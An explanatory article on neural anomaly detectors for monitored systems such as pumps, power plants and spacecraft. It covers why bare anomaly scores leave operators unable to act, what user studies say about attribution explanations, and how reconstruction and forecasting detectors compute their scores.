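# Why operators need reasons from anomaly detectors, and why deep reconstruction-based detectors struggle to give them

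## What does an anomaly detector tell an operator?

An anomaly detector is a program that monitors measurements from a running system and raises an alert when they stop looking normal. Researchers have built detectors for power plants, water networks, computer servers, hospitals and spacecraft. The operator is the person who receives the alert and has to decide what to do about it, such as a control-room engineer, a maintenance technician or a security analyst. Many of the newer detectors are neural networks. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) classifies 409 designs published between 2019 and 2024, most of which output a number that rises when the data look strange.

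### From readings to an alert

Suppose a water pump has three sensors, for flow, pressure and motor temperature, each giving a reading every minute. In this field, "sensor" can mean anything that yields a series of numbers, such as a valve position or the length of a queue in a software system. The pump's three series, recorded at the same times, form a multivariate time series. A detector usually takes a window of readings, say the last 30 minutes, which for the pump is a table of 3 rows and 30 columns. It turns the whole table into one anomaly score, typically by measuring how far the readings are from what a model of normal behaviour would have produced. If the score exceeds a threshold, written δ, the operator gets an alert.

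One detector covering all three sensors can catch faults that a separate limit on each would miss, although the limits would be easier to understand. When a pump runs at constant speed, its flow normally rises as pressure falls. If flow and pressure fall together, something is wrong, but limits on the individual sensors won't catch it if each reading stays within its usual daily range. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this a channel-correlation anomaly. Such anomalies are a good argument for joint models, but they also make it hard to say which sensor is to blame, because the abnormality is in the relation between two of them.

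Someone has to choose the threshold δ. One common method is to collect the scores from a stretch of normal data and set δ = μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores and z is tuned. Lowering δ catches more faults, but technicians also end up inspecting more healthy pumps. Zhong and colleagues point out that when the plant's routine changes, the scores shift and a fixed threshold no longer fits.

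### Why detectors learn from normal data

Training a network to name every fault requires examples of each, and few plants have them. Faults are rare, so a pump may run for years without a particular one. They also vary, from a slow drift to a sudden spike. Nobody has labelled most of the records, and the existing labels usually distinguish only "anomalous" from "normal", without identifying the mechanism. So the usual approach is to train on a period that engineers believe to be normal and treat departures from it as suspect.

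Papers use different names for training on normal samples only. *GT-PSSM* (2026), which describes one such detector, calls the setting "unsupervised" and gives scarce labels as the reason for using it. *ARTA* (2026), which describes another, calls it "semi-supervised". Even the assumption that normal samples are available may be too optimistic. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for live data, notes that reliable information about normal behaviour is often missing as well. Some detectors therefore do without a clean training period and look for unusual stretches within whatever data they have.

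Training on normal data considerably limits what a detector can explain. Alves and colleagues note that a classifier with good labels can distinguish one type of anomaly from another, which a detector that produces only scores cannot do. A network trained only on data from a healthy pump has no representation of "blocked inlet". It can detect that the pump has changed, but it cannot identify the fault.

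### Counting the mistakes

A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no anomaly, and a missed anomaly is one that raises no alert. Suppose the pump runs for 10,000 minutes, about a week, and 50 of those minutes are anomalous. The detector flags 80 minutes, 40 of them correctly.

- Precision, the share of flagged minutes that were truly anomalous, is 40/80, or 0.5.
- Recall, the share of anomalous minutes that the detector flagged, is 40/50, or 0.8.
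- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.62.

Accuracy would be useless here, since a detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.5% of the time. Because anomalies are rare, the false alarm rate also understates the problem for the operator. Only 40 of the 9,950 normal minutes (0.4%) set off an alert, but half of the alerts the operator receives are false.

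Published F1 values need careful interpretation because many papers compute them after a step called point adjustment. If the 50 bad minutes belong to a single fault and the detector flags just one of them, point adjustment counts all 50 as detected. One alert per fault may be all an operator needs, but the adjustment can raise F1 so much that random scores look competitive, as Zhong and colleagues warn. F1 also measures only whether the alerts came at the right times, so a detector with an F1 of 1 could still leave the operator with no idea what to do next.

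### What an operator may ask

Safety engineers worked out what an alarm should provide long before neural networks were used to detect anomalies. In 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, Rankin, Duvernoy and colleagues prepared *Near-Term Improvements for Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Annunciator Systems* for the US nuclear regulator. The report gave an alarm system four functions: to alert operators to a deviation, inform them of its priority and nature, guide their first response, and confirm whether the response worked. *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015) described the operator's side of the same process: perceive the alarm and keep it in view, diagnose its cause and location, plan a response, and carry it out. Zhong and colleagues want anomaly detectors to provide the exact time span and the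 sensors involved, the path from root cause to knock-on effects, and a comparison with normal behaviour.

Put together, these come to roughly six questions about any alert:

- Is it real?
- When did it start?
- Which part of the system is affected?
- How do the readings differ from normal ones?
- What caused it?
- How urgent is it?

An operator who sees a score of 0.97 against a threshold of 0.80 can use it to judge whether the alert is real and, perhaps, how urgent it is. The operator can't tell from the score which part is affected, what differs from normal or what the cause is. A single score also doesn't show when the problem began. A detector that scores every moment, like the one in *ARTA*, produces a curve, and the operator can see when it began to climb. But with a 30-minute window, the curve may start climbing well after the fault began, and a slow leak could run for days before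 the curve moved at all.

Even on the two questions where it helps, the score is less informative than it looks, because a high score means the data is unusual, which does not necessarily indicate a fault. Alves and colleagues separate anomalies from novelties, which are new but possibly harmless. If a maintenance crew fits a larger impeller (the rotor that drives the water), every reading shifts and the score may jump, even though the pump is in better condition than before.

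The score doesn't necessarily show how urgent a problem is, because it measures distance from familiar data, and harm does not have to grow with that distance. Alves and colleagues describe the score as a measure of severity, which seems too generous. A temperature probe that comes loose and reads −40 °C could produce an enormous score but do little harm, while a bearing that runs a few degrees warm may be about to wreck the motor.

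A test on a real system gives some evidence for this worry. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) injected disk, server and software failures into a cloud-storage cluster that reports 171 metrics. Neural detectors trained on normal data did well on the faint failures, but a clustering method with no such training was more robust on the server failures, which disturbed the whole cluster. Stanzione and colleagues suggest that the networks can become unreliable when most of the metrics move outside the range seen in training. If that is right, the worst events may not get the clearest scores. Duration may be a better guide to severity, since Zhong and colleagues observe that anomalies of different lengths often differ in seriousness, but an operator can use it only after the anomaly has lasted a while.

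Ordinary plant alarms are easier to act on because each has a narrow meaning. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response. An engineer can write one for "tank level above 90%". It is hard to see what the response to "anomaly score above 0.80" would be, because a leak, a clogged filter and a loose probe can all produce that score.

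### What moved the score and what broke

Suppose now that the alert does come with reasons, and that they are perfect. It still matters what they are reasons for.

An explanation of the detector's score can show that nearly all of the 0.97 came from flow and pressure in the last 18 minutes, but it takes an explanation of the plant to show that the strainer at the pump's inlet is clogged. Control engineers have distinguished symptoms from faults in this way since at least the 1990s. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a symptom as a change in an observable quantity from its normal behaviour, and a fault as an unpermitted deviation in a property of the system itself. An explanation of the score, however good, lists only symptoms. Determining the kind, size, location and time of the fault is called fault diagnosis,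 and it comes after detection.

*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) distinguishes explaining an anomaly from interpreting it, and defines a function for each. The explanation function B maps an observation x from D sensors to D numbers between 0 and 1, which sum to no more than 1. Each number is the share of the anomaly attributed to one sensor. The interpretation function I then maps those shares to a set of diagnostic conditions that the expert knows about. It returns a set because more than one condition may fit.

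A clogged inlet strainer lowers the pump's flow and pressure together, and so does a worn impeller. If the two faults produce the same readings, B assigns them the same blame, and no improvement to B can distinguish them. To do that, the operator needs information that the detector didn't have, such as the date of the last overhaul or the result of inspecting the strainer.

Sipple and Youssef report a case of this kind from an office building. A device that regulates ventilation and heating had an intermittent fault in its temperature sensor. The data showed airflow far above its set point, a hot-water valve open at around 100%, and a room colder than it should have been. The detector, trained on the history of 203 similar devices, separated bad observations from good ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering). But a technician who saw airflow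 at the top of a list of suspects and replaced the airflow sensor would have replaced the wrong part.

In the other case, by contrast, the abnormal reading was closely tied to the broken component. A light aircraft's fuel pump partially failed in flight, and fuel pressure, normally between 50 and 80 psi, rose to between 80 and 120. Knowing that the fuel pressure was abnormal is nearly enough for a mechanic to diagnose the fault. How useful an explanation of the detector is therefore depends on how closely the system's readings track its parts, which is a property of the plant and its instruments.

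An explanation of the detector's behavior is useful even when it doesn't identify the cause of the anomaly. If the whole score came from a probe that a colleague unplugged this morning, the operator can dismiss the alert in seconds. Engineers can also discover that a detector is reacting to something irrelevant. But *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) justifies explanation by the operator's need to know why an anomaly occurred, so as to diagnose the fault, correct it and keep it from happening again. For that, the operator needs an explanation of what happened in the plant.

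### Explainability and interpretability

The literature has two words that ought to mark this distinction, and its authors do not agree on what they mean.

Sipple and Youssef use "explainability" for the algorithm's job, which is to extract an explanation from the model that describes the anomaly's symptoms. They use "interpretability" for the expert's job, which is to combine that explanation with knowledge of the system and form a hypothesis about the cause. Stanzione and colleagues use "explainability" similarly, for identifying which parts of the input contributed to the anomaly. But by "interpretability" they mean the ability to give an understandable account of the anomaly's nature and context. They treat this as something a machine can do, and they test language models for it with a questionnaire. Zhong and colleagues use "interpretability" for everything from naming sensors to tracing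 causes. Stanzione and colleagues say that many authors treat the two words as interchangeable.

A paper that advertises an "interpretable" detector may offer anything from a bar chart of sensors to a named fault, and an operator would value these very differently, so plainer terms are safer. An attribution divides responsibility for an alert among the sensors, usually as a ranking. A diagnosis identifies what happened in the monitored system. An explanation of any kind is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the detector's score, which is separate from whether it is right about the plant. An attribution that ranks flow and pressure highest can be entirely faithful without showing whether the strainer or the impeller is at fault, while an experienced mechanic can correctly name the strainer without knowing anything about the score.

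## Why is a score not enough for the people who act on it?

When an alert contains only a score, someone has to spend time checking whether it is real. Suppose a company scores 200 systems once a minute, which makes 200 × 1,440 = 288,000 scores a day. If the systems are almost always healthy and 0.05% of normal scores exceed the threshold, the company gets about 144 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes about 36 hours, or four and a half eight-hour shifts.

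In practice, false alarms would probably take less work than this, because they cluster in time. Two 30-minute windows that start a minute apart share 29 minutes of data, so if the score is over the threshold at 10:00, it will probably still be over it at 10:01. If the 144 alarms came in runs of 12, there would be 12 separate events, and checking them would take three hours. A team can't tell from the false alarm rate alone how clustered its alarms are.

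If the alarms don't cluster, the company could raise the threshold. To fit the checking into one eight-hour shift, it would have to cut the rate from 0.05% to about 0.011%, and it would probably miss some faint faults. Or it could keep the threshold and give reasons with each alert, to help cut the average check from 15 minutes to a little over three.

The rules for ordinary plant alarms assume that the operator can respond quickly. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, the American and international standards on alarm management, define an alarm as signalling a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, accepts an average of up to about one alarm every ten minutes for one operator, or 144 a day. That rate is manageable when each alarm has a defined response, but if each took 15 minutes to understand, the queue would grow all day. A bare anomaly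 score hardly counts as an alarm under the standards' definition, and it may belong on a maintenance engineer's list rather than on the control-room screen.

### Alarms without reasons

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's network for intrusions, often around the clock, and already deal with large numbers of alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven of these centres. The title of their paper, *99% False Positives*, comes from a lead analyst who gave that figure and added that "we still have to look at them".

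That 99% is one person's impression, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that it mostly consisted of "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches something that turns out to be legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold an item called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, which attackers try to insert through web forms, so every sale set off an alarm. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after an investigation showed that a customer's Friday traffic was missing because it didn't work on Fridays. In both cases, the analysts needed to know something about the customer, and better detection would not have helped much.

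Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that security staff did not see false positives as a significant problem. Benign triggers may explain part of the disagreement, since an analyst who doesn't count them as false positives has far fewer to complain about.

The interviewees also complained about alarms that came without reasons. Vendors often keep their detection logic secret, so the analyst gets a one-sentence description and has to go through the raw network traffic to see what happened. One incident responder said that an alarm isn't actionable "if you don't tell me the reason you fire". A lead analyst said that ambiguous alarms often led to no action at all. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target, whose new $1.6 million detection tool had caught the malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis,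 which ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that the team had become sceptical of the tool's alarms.

The researchers recommend that an alarm be reliable, explainable, analytical (it helps analysts pursue their own questions), contextual and transferable (it adapts to the site). But only two of the 20 people surveyed used tools based on machine learning, so most of the complaints were about human-written rules. A score from a neural network usually comes with even less description than a rule, so analysts would presumably like it less, though this study can't confirm that.

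People who check alerts often have to convince someone else as well. For *PIXAL*, Montambault, Brumar and colleagues (2022) interviewed six data analysts, five at a car insurer and one in health care. All six wanted to turn flagged data points into patterns they could report, because their managers could not act on individual points without a higher-level explanation. None felt comfortable reporting a detector's output without inspecting it first.

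*Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), an industry perspective, says that alerts commonly need an explanation of both the score and the outside event behind it. With a simple forecasting method, the score is fairly easy to explain by showing the forecast, the reasons for it and how far the reading was from it. The managers in the *PIXAL* interviews wanted to know the outside event, but finding it usually takes information from beyond the series.

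### The operators at Boxberg

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe an alert dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired power station at Boxberg, in Germany. Four or five operators watch the unit around the clock. The team that built the dashboard came mainly from the engineering company ABB and from LEAG, which runs the plant.

Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed form. They trained it on data from normal operation, so it rebuilds abnormal readings poorly, and the size of the error becomes the anomaly score. An operator who selected an anomaly on the dashboard could see:

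- when the anomaly occurred and how high it scored
- past anomalies that resembled it
- a ring-shaped chart of how much each sensor had contributed
- a sensor's actual trend next to the trend the autoencoder had rebuilt, which stood in for normal behaviour
- the ordinary plant alarms from the same period.

To draw the ring chart, the software adds up each sensor's error over the period of the anomaly. This raw-error ranking, the simplest kind of attribution, orders sensors by how badly the model rebuilt their readings. The search for similar cases compares the pattern of these errors with those of past anomalies. If a matching anomaly two weeks earlier came from a clog in a roller mill, another clog may be the cause. This gets closer to a diagnosis than the ring chart does, but only if someone investigated the earlier case and recorded its cause.

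In September 2023 the team interviewed five operators, who were at the training centre for a regular course, for about 15 minutes each. Some were trainees with a few months' experience, and others had been at the plant since it was built 40 years earlier. The operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). The ring chart got the best ratings of all the explanations because it would help them decide where to send a field operator.

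Most of them also found the comparison of actual and normal trends absolutely helpful. The plant's existing screens don't show it, and operators have to look up a sensor's limits in another part of the control system. The operators liked having the relevant plant alarms picked out, because searching for them takes time. The researchers had doubted that an alarm list would add anything, since operators can already see every alarm. Much of what the operators valued was faster access to information the plant already had, and the alarm list doesn't explain anything about the neural network.

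All five operators agreed that AI may alert them but should never intervene by itself. They wanted to judge whether an anomaly was real before anyone acted on it, and they need more than a score to do that. They were also wary of a button for confirming or rejecting alerts. The team planned to retrain the detector on this feedback, and the operators worried that "chronic dissenters" would reject every alert and so train it not to flag real anomalies.

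Five people is a very small sample. They rated a demonstration that ran on archived data, in interviews with the team that built it, and none of them had to use the demonstration to diagnose a fault. Dix and colleagues also don't report how often the ring chart picks out the wrong sensor, which matters if someone will go to the sensor it indicates.

### A short list or a safe one?

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, asked practitioners how much error they would tolerate. Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers and instruments that run power grids, factories and waterworks. The researchers recruited seven survey respondents through email flyers and LinkedIn messages. Most worked in security or engineering, and one supervised operators of unmanned vehicles. All had used rule-based detectors, and four had used machine learning.

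Three of the seven complained about false positives, which sent operators on "wild goose chases". Two said alerts lacked the data and context needed to trace the cause. Several thought attributions could help, for example in choosing which tests to run next or which page of the runbook (the written procedure for an incident) to consult.

Fung and colleagues then showed them a sample alert from an attack on a water treatment plant with 34 sensors. The alert listed sensors in order of attribution score. They varied how many sensors the list contained and how often it would leave out the one the attacker had manipulated. Respondents rated each combination from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). The table gives the average ratings, with the share of attacks in which the list would leave out the manipulated sensor in brackets.

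| Sensors shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of five sensors scored 4.14 at the low error rate and 1.57 at the high one. A list of all 34 sensors always includes the right one, but it scored 2.43, presumably because it doesn't rule any out.

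Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would prefer to see 10 to 20 sensors. The table doesn't clearly support this, because the longer lists mostly came with lower error rates. When the error rate is the same, the shorter list usually scores as well or better. At 10%, five sensors scored 4.14 and 20 scored 3.14. At 20%, two sensors and ten sensors tied at 2.86. The exception is at 5%, where 20 sensors beat ten by 0.14, equivalent to one extra point from one of the seven respondents. In the written comments, two respondents generally wanted more information, while another wanted less because each false lead takes effort to investigate. The respondents do seem to have cared about the error rate, but the best length for the list is still an open question.

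The high error rates were realistic. On data from the same water plant, ranking by raw error with one type of network was wrong about as often, while the best combination of methods came closer to the medium rates. So the Boxberg operators gave their top mark to a kind of chart that might have scored around 2 or lower in this survey, with its error rates stated. The comparison is loose because the people, plants and questions differed, but it suggests that high ratings for an attribution chart may depend on operators not being told how often it is wrong.

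### Reading an explanation correctly

An accurate attribution can still mislead an operator who misunderstands it. This happened often in an evaluation with 14 control-room operators, eight from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the tests in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, and Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) describe what the operators said in interviews in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The model forecast how the process would develop and raised no anomaly alerts, but its dashboard included a matrix, much like an attribution, that showed how much weight the model gave each sensor.

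In one test, the researchers covered the forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only four relied on the explanations. The rest predicted the process from the sensors they normally watch. Brorsson and colleagues point out that these operators predict the process all day, so some may have fallen back on a familiar method. At the mine, all eight operators had trouble finding what they needed. It took several follow-up questions to establish that the display was missing some of the sensors the operators normally use.

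Most operators did not understand the matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI tended to think an "important" sensor would cause the forecast change. At the pulp mill, where the model predicted a quality measure called Kappa, some were confused that Kappa itself was listed as important. The recent values of a series often help predict its next ones, so Kappa can be important to the forecast without causing the change. Operators also mistook a display of the model's past precision for the acceptable limits of the process. Most believed the model could make adjustments by itself to improve the results.

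The matrix helped operators decide which sensors to examine first, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that importance scores alone were not enough. With an anomaly alert, the same misreading could send a technician to the wrong part.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The studies at Boxberg, in industrial control and at the mine and mill involved 26 people in total. None measured whether explanations helped anyone handle alerts better. Experiments in which the researchers know the right answer can test that, although most have used tables, text or images rather than sensor data.

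*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two such experiments with 159 participants, mostly students. SHAP is a popular method that gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. In the first, 102 undergraduates reviewed alerts from a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case without a SHAP explanation and then with one, and had to say whether the model was right.

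Participants were right 59% of the time without the SHAP explanation and 61% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. A further test ruled out a difference as large as five percentage points, so the result isn't just due to having too few participants. Mental effort hardly changed either. In the second experiment, 57 people judged predictions about school grades, and SHAP again made no significant difference to their accuracy.

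The explanations did affect how people reasoned. In one grades case, 2 of 20 participants mentioned the number of absences when they had no explanation, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a SHAP chart that attributed a large share of the prediction to it. But in written reflections on the first experiment, participants cited the model's confidence score more than any other evidence except the case's own data. Weerts and colleagues find this worrying because such scores often don't match how frequently the model is right. An operator might rely on an anomaly score in the same way, even with a good attribution beside it.

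These experiments may underestimate how much an attribution can help in a plant. The income model used five inputs and the grades model 13, few enough for a person to read through without help. With 171 metrics, as in the storage cluster that Stanzione and colleagues tested, a ranking could save a lot of searching. The second experiment was also supposed to measure speed, which could have shown whether attributions save time, but the timing data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so Weerts and colleagues drew no conclusion from them.

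Explanations may make people more inclined to agree with the machine whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without a written explanation and 74.6% with one. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, not a significant change. The explanations improved the overall results but didn't help people tell good advice from bad. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe whatever sounded plausible without examining it closely. It proposes offering supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, so that the user doesn't dismiss good advice.

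*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence on the other side. In the study, the workers on one shift at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 product images. All saw the AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless product, and some also saw a heatmap that marked where the defect might be.

Workers' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faultless and defective products, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. The AI alone reached 95.6%, so workers who had only the score did worse than they would have by always agreeing with the AI. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

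The same team ran a similar test with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But the radiologists who had heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. Most of the benefit therefore came from agreeing with the AI when it was right.

One likely reason for the difference is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with the picture of a good product and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist has a harder time confirming a lung lesion by looking. An operator who learns that a pressure sensor contributed 60% of an anomaly score is probably worse off than the radiologist, because there may be nothing on the screen to check the 60% against. The trend comparison at Boxberg gives the operator something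 to look at, but the "normal" trend comes from the same autoencoder that raised the alert, so if the model is wrong about what is normal, the comparison will be wrong too. Inspecting the pump or reading a second instrument on the same pipe would be a better check.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the operator's job, in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. Thirty people diagnosed anomalies with the help of an AI agent's recommendations, in one session with explanations and in another without. With explanations, they performed better, felt more confident and trusted the agent more. The agent's accuracy was high, medium or low, depending on the group. Accuracy significantly affected people's performance but not their trust in the agent. So explanations can help with diagnosis, at least when the agent also recommends an answer,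 which an attribution doesn't do. But people may not become more careful when the agent is less accurate.

Asking people whether an explanation helped won't reveal whether it misled them. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a study in which 32 people judged explanations of defects in images. It counts an explanation as misleading if the person found it helpful but then reached the wrong verdict on the AI's prediction. By that measure, 3.1% of the explanations from the paper's own system were misleading, compared with 11.7% and 18.4% for two other systems. One of those two was rated slightly more helpful than the paper's system, so a ranking based on user ratings would have favoured it even though it misled people more often. An operator who receives a convincing reason for a false alarm may spend more than 15 minutes on it.

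People can also make the right decision without knowing why it is right. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases built from real alarms raised there. The analysts judged whether each alarm was true or false and explained their answer in their own words. Their decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence indicated who would explain well. Some analysts said information was missing, although they had all the tools they needed.

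One of the six cases was a routine vulnerability scan that the organisation runs on its own network. The correct decision may be enough to close a single alarm, but an analyst who dismisses this one without recognising the scan will have to investigate again the next time it runs.

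## How do reconstruction and forecasting detectors produce a score?

Most neural detectors estimate what each sensor should have read and score the difference between that estimate and the actual reading. A reconstruction detector, such as the autoencoder at Boxberg, makes this estimate by reconstructing readings it has already received. A forecasting detector predicts each reading from earlier ones.

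### Rebuilding a window

Holly, Heel and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems*, describe a reconstruction detector for an industrial refrigeration system with 34 sensors. The software goes through these steps:

1. Average each sensor's readings into one value per minute, and add the month, hour and weekday as three more series.
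2. Rescale every series to run from 0 to 1, so that a sensor with large units doesn't dominate.
3. Cut the data into windows of 10 minutes, each with 37 × 10 = 370 numbers.
4. Compress the window. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the 370 numbers into 185, which make up the code.
5. Rebuild the window. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into 370 numbers.
6. Subtract each rebuilt value from the actual one to get a residual.
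7. Square the residuals and average them.
8. Raise an alert if the average exceeds a threshold.

The average in step 7 is the mean squared error, or MSE. For n sensors and a window of w readings,

MSE = (1 / nw) × Σᵢ Σₜ (xᵢₜ − x̂ᵢₜ)²

where xᵢₜ is the actual reading of sensor i at moment t, and x̂ᵢₜ is the rebuilt one. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling out. It also gives large misses extra weight, so that one residual of 3 counts as much as nine residuals of 1.

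The threshold is again μ + zσ. To choose z, Holly and colleagues compared the detector's alerts with labels they had generated from experts' limits for individual sensors. So even a detector that learns without labels may need some to set its threshold before it can be used.

Training adjusts the network to make the MSE small. The code has only half as many numbers as the window, which discourages the network from copying its input. The network has to use regularities in the data, such as two temperatures that normally rise together. A fault that breaks one of these regularities should produce large residuals.

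An abnormal reading doesn't always produce a large error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can give a score of zero to readings that are arbitrarily far from normal. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe always agree, and normally read between 40 and 60. An autoencoder can compress each pair of readings to their average and rebuild both from it. If the pipe bursts and both meters jump to 500, the average is 500 and so are both rebuilt readings. The error is therefore zero, although an ordinary high-flow alarm would have caught the burst. Bouman and Heskes saw the same behaviour in nonlinear networks, but they tested these on synthetic tables and images, not on time series.

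USAD, a well-known reconstruction detector, tries to make the error more informative by rebuilding the data twice. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) explains that it has one encoder and two decoders, which form two autoencoders. In the second phase of training, the second autoencoder learns to distinguish real data from data rebuilt by the first, while the first learns to make them harder to distinguish. The score is a weighted sum of two errors, one from the first autoencoder alone and one from passing the data through both.

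### Scoring by probability

A plain autoencoder treats a miss of 3 the same way on every sensor, even if one of them normally jitters by that much. A variational autoencoder can allow for the jitter. Its encoder produces a range of plausible codes for the window instead of just one. For each code, the decoder gives every reading a probability distribution, with a mean and a spread. The score measures how probable the actual readings are under those distributions. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018), which presents a detector called Donut, writes this "reconstruction probability" as

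E over q(z|x) of log p(x|z)

Here x is the window and z is a code. The encoder gives q(z|x), the distribution of plausible codes for that window, and the decoder gives p(x|z), the probability density of the actual readings given a code. E means the average over the codes.

If the decoder uses a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula for a single reading is

log p(x|z) = −½ log(2πs²) − (x − m)² / 2s²

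The last term is the squared residual divided by 2s², where s is the spread. For a residual of 3, the score is about −5.4 if s is 1 and −2.5 if s is 3, because the same residual is less surprising on a noisier sensor. Lower scores are more suspicious, so the detector raises an alert when the score falls below the threshold.

The best-known detector of this type is OmniAnomaly, introduced in *Robust anomaly detection for multivariate time series through stochastic recurrent neural network* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It combines a variational autoencoder with recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, so the code also reflects how the readings have changed over time.

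*Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes how OmniAnomaly sets its threshold. The software fits a curve to the lowest scores from the training data and uses it to estimate the level that only a tiny share of normal scores, such as one in 10,000, would fall below. The original instructions suggested searching for the best threshold between −400 and 400 for one server, but Alves, Martins and colleagues had to search from −10,000 to 1,000 to cover all 28 servers in the dataset. An operator in charge of two servers therefore can't assume that a score of −300 means the same thing on both.

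### Predicting the next reading

A forecasting detector takes the last w readings and predicts the next one:

x̂ₜ = f(xₜ₋w, …, xₜ₋₁)

The residual is xₜ − x̂ₜ, as before, but the network predicts x̂ₜ without access to xₜ, so it can't copy the anomalous reading. Boggia and colleagues suggest that forecasters may respond more strongly to readings that are odd only in context, especially in a fast-changing series.

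An influential early example is *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It describes a detector for the Curiosity rover on Mars and for SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. The team trained a separate network for each telemetry channel, the spacecraft equivalent of a sensor. Each network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that can retain information over long sequences. It predicted the channel's next value from the last 250 values and a record of the commands sent to the spacecraft. The commands help because a sudden jump may be normal if someone has just ordered it.

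To turn forecast errors into alerts, the software first smoothed their absolute values, because forecasting models often fail to predict abrupt but normal changes. It then tried thresholds between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the mean of the recent errors. For each threshold, it calculated how much removing the errors above it reduced the mean and standard deviation of the rest, with a penalty for flagging many points or many separate stretches. It chose the threshold with the largest reduction after the penalty.

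A final step, called pruning, discarded peaks that barely stood out. In one example, two stretches crossed the threshold, with peak errors of 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest error below the threshold was 0.00994. The drop from the first peak to the second was 23%, so the first remained an anomaly. The drop from the second peak to the highest error below the threshold was 7%, less than the required 10%, so the software reclassified the second as normal.

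Hundman and colleagues tested the system on 105 anomalies taken from the two missions' incident reports. Pruning raised precision from 48.9% to 87.5%, while recall fell from 84.8% to 80.0%. Pruning was worth having, but it makes an individual alert harder to explain. Whether a given residual raises an alert depends on the previous 2,100 errors, about a day and a half of data, and on the height of the other peaks. An engineer therefore can't tell from the residual alone why a similar blip yesterday didn't raise an alert.

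Hundman and colleagues trained one network per channel partly because LSTMs struggle to predict many channels at once. They also wanted engineers to be able to trace an alert to a channel. With a single detector for a whole subsystem, engineers would have had to search many channels to find the source of the problem.

The drawback is that each network predicts its own channel without data from the others. If the pump's flow and pressure fell together, both networks might produce low anomaly scores. Hundman and colleagues acknowledge that they addressed dependencies between channels only partly, through a visual display.

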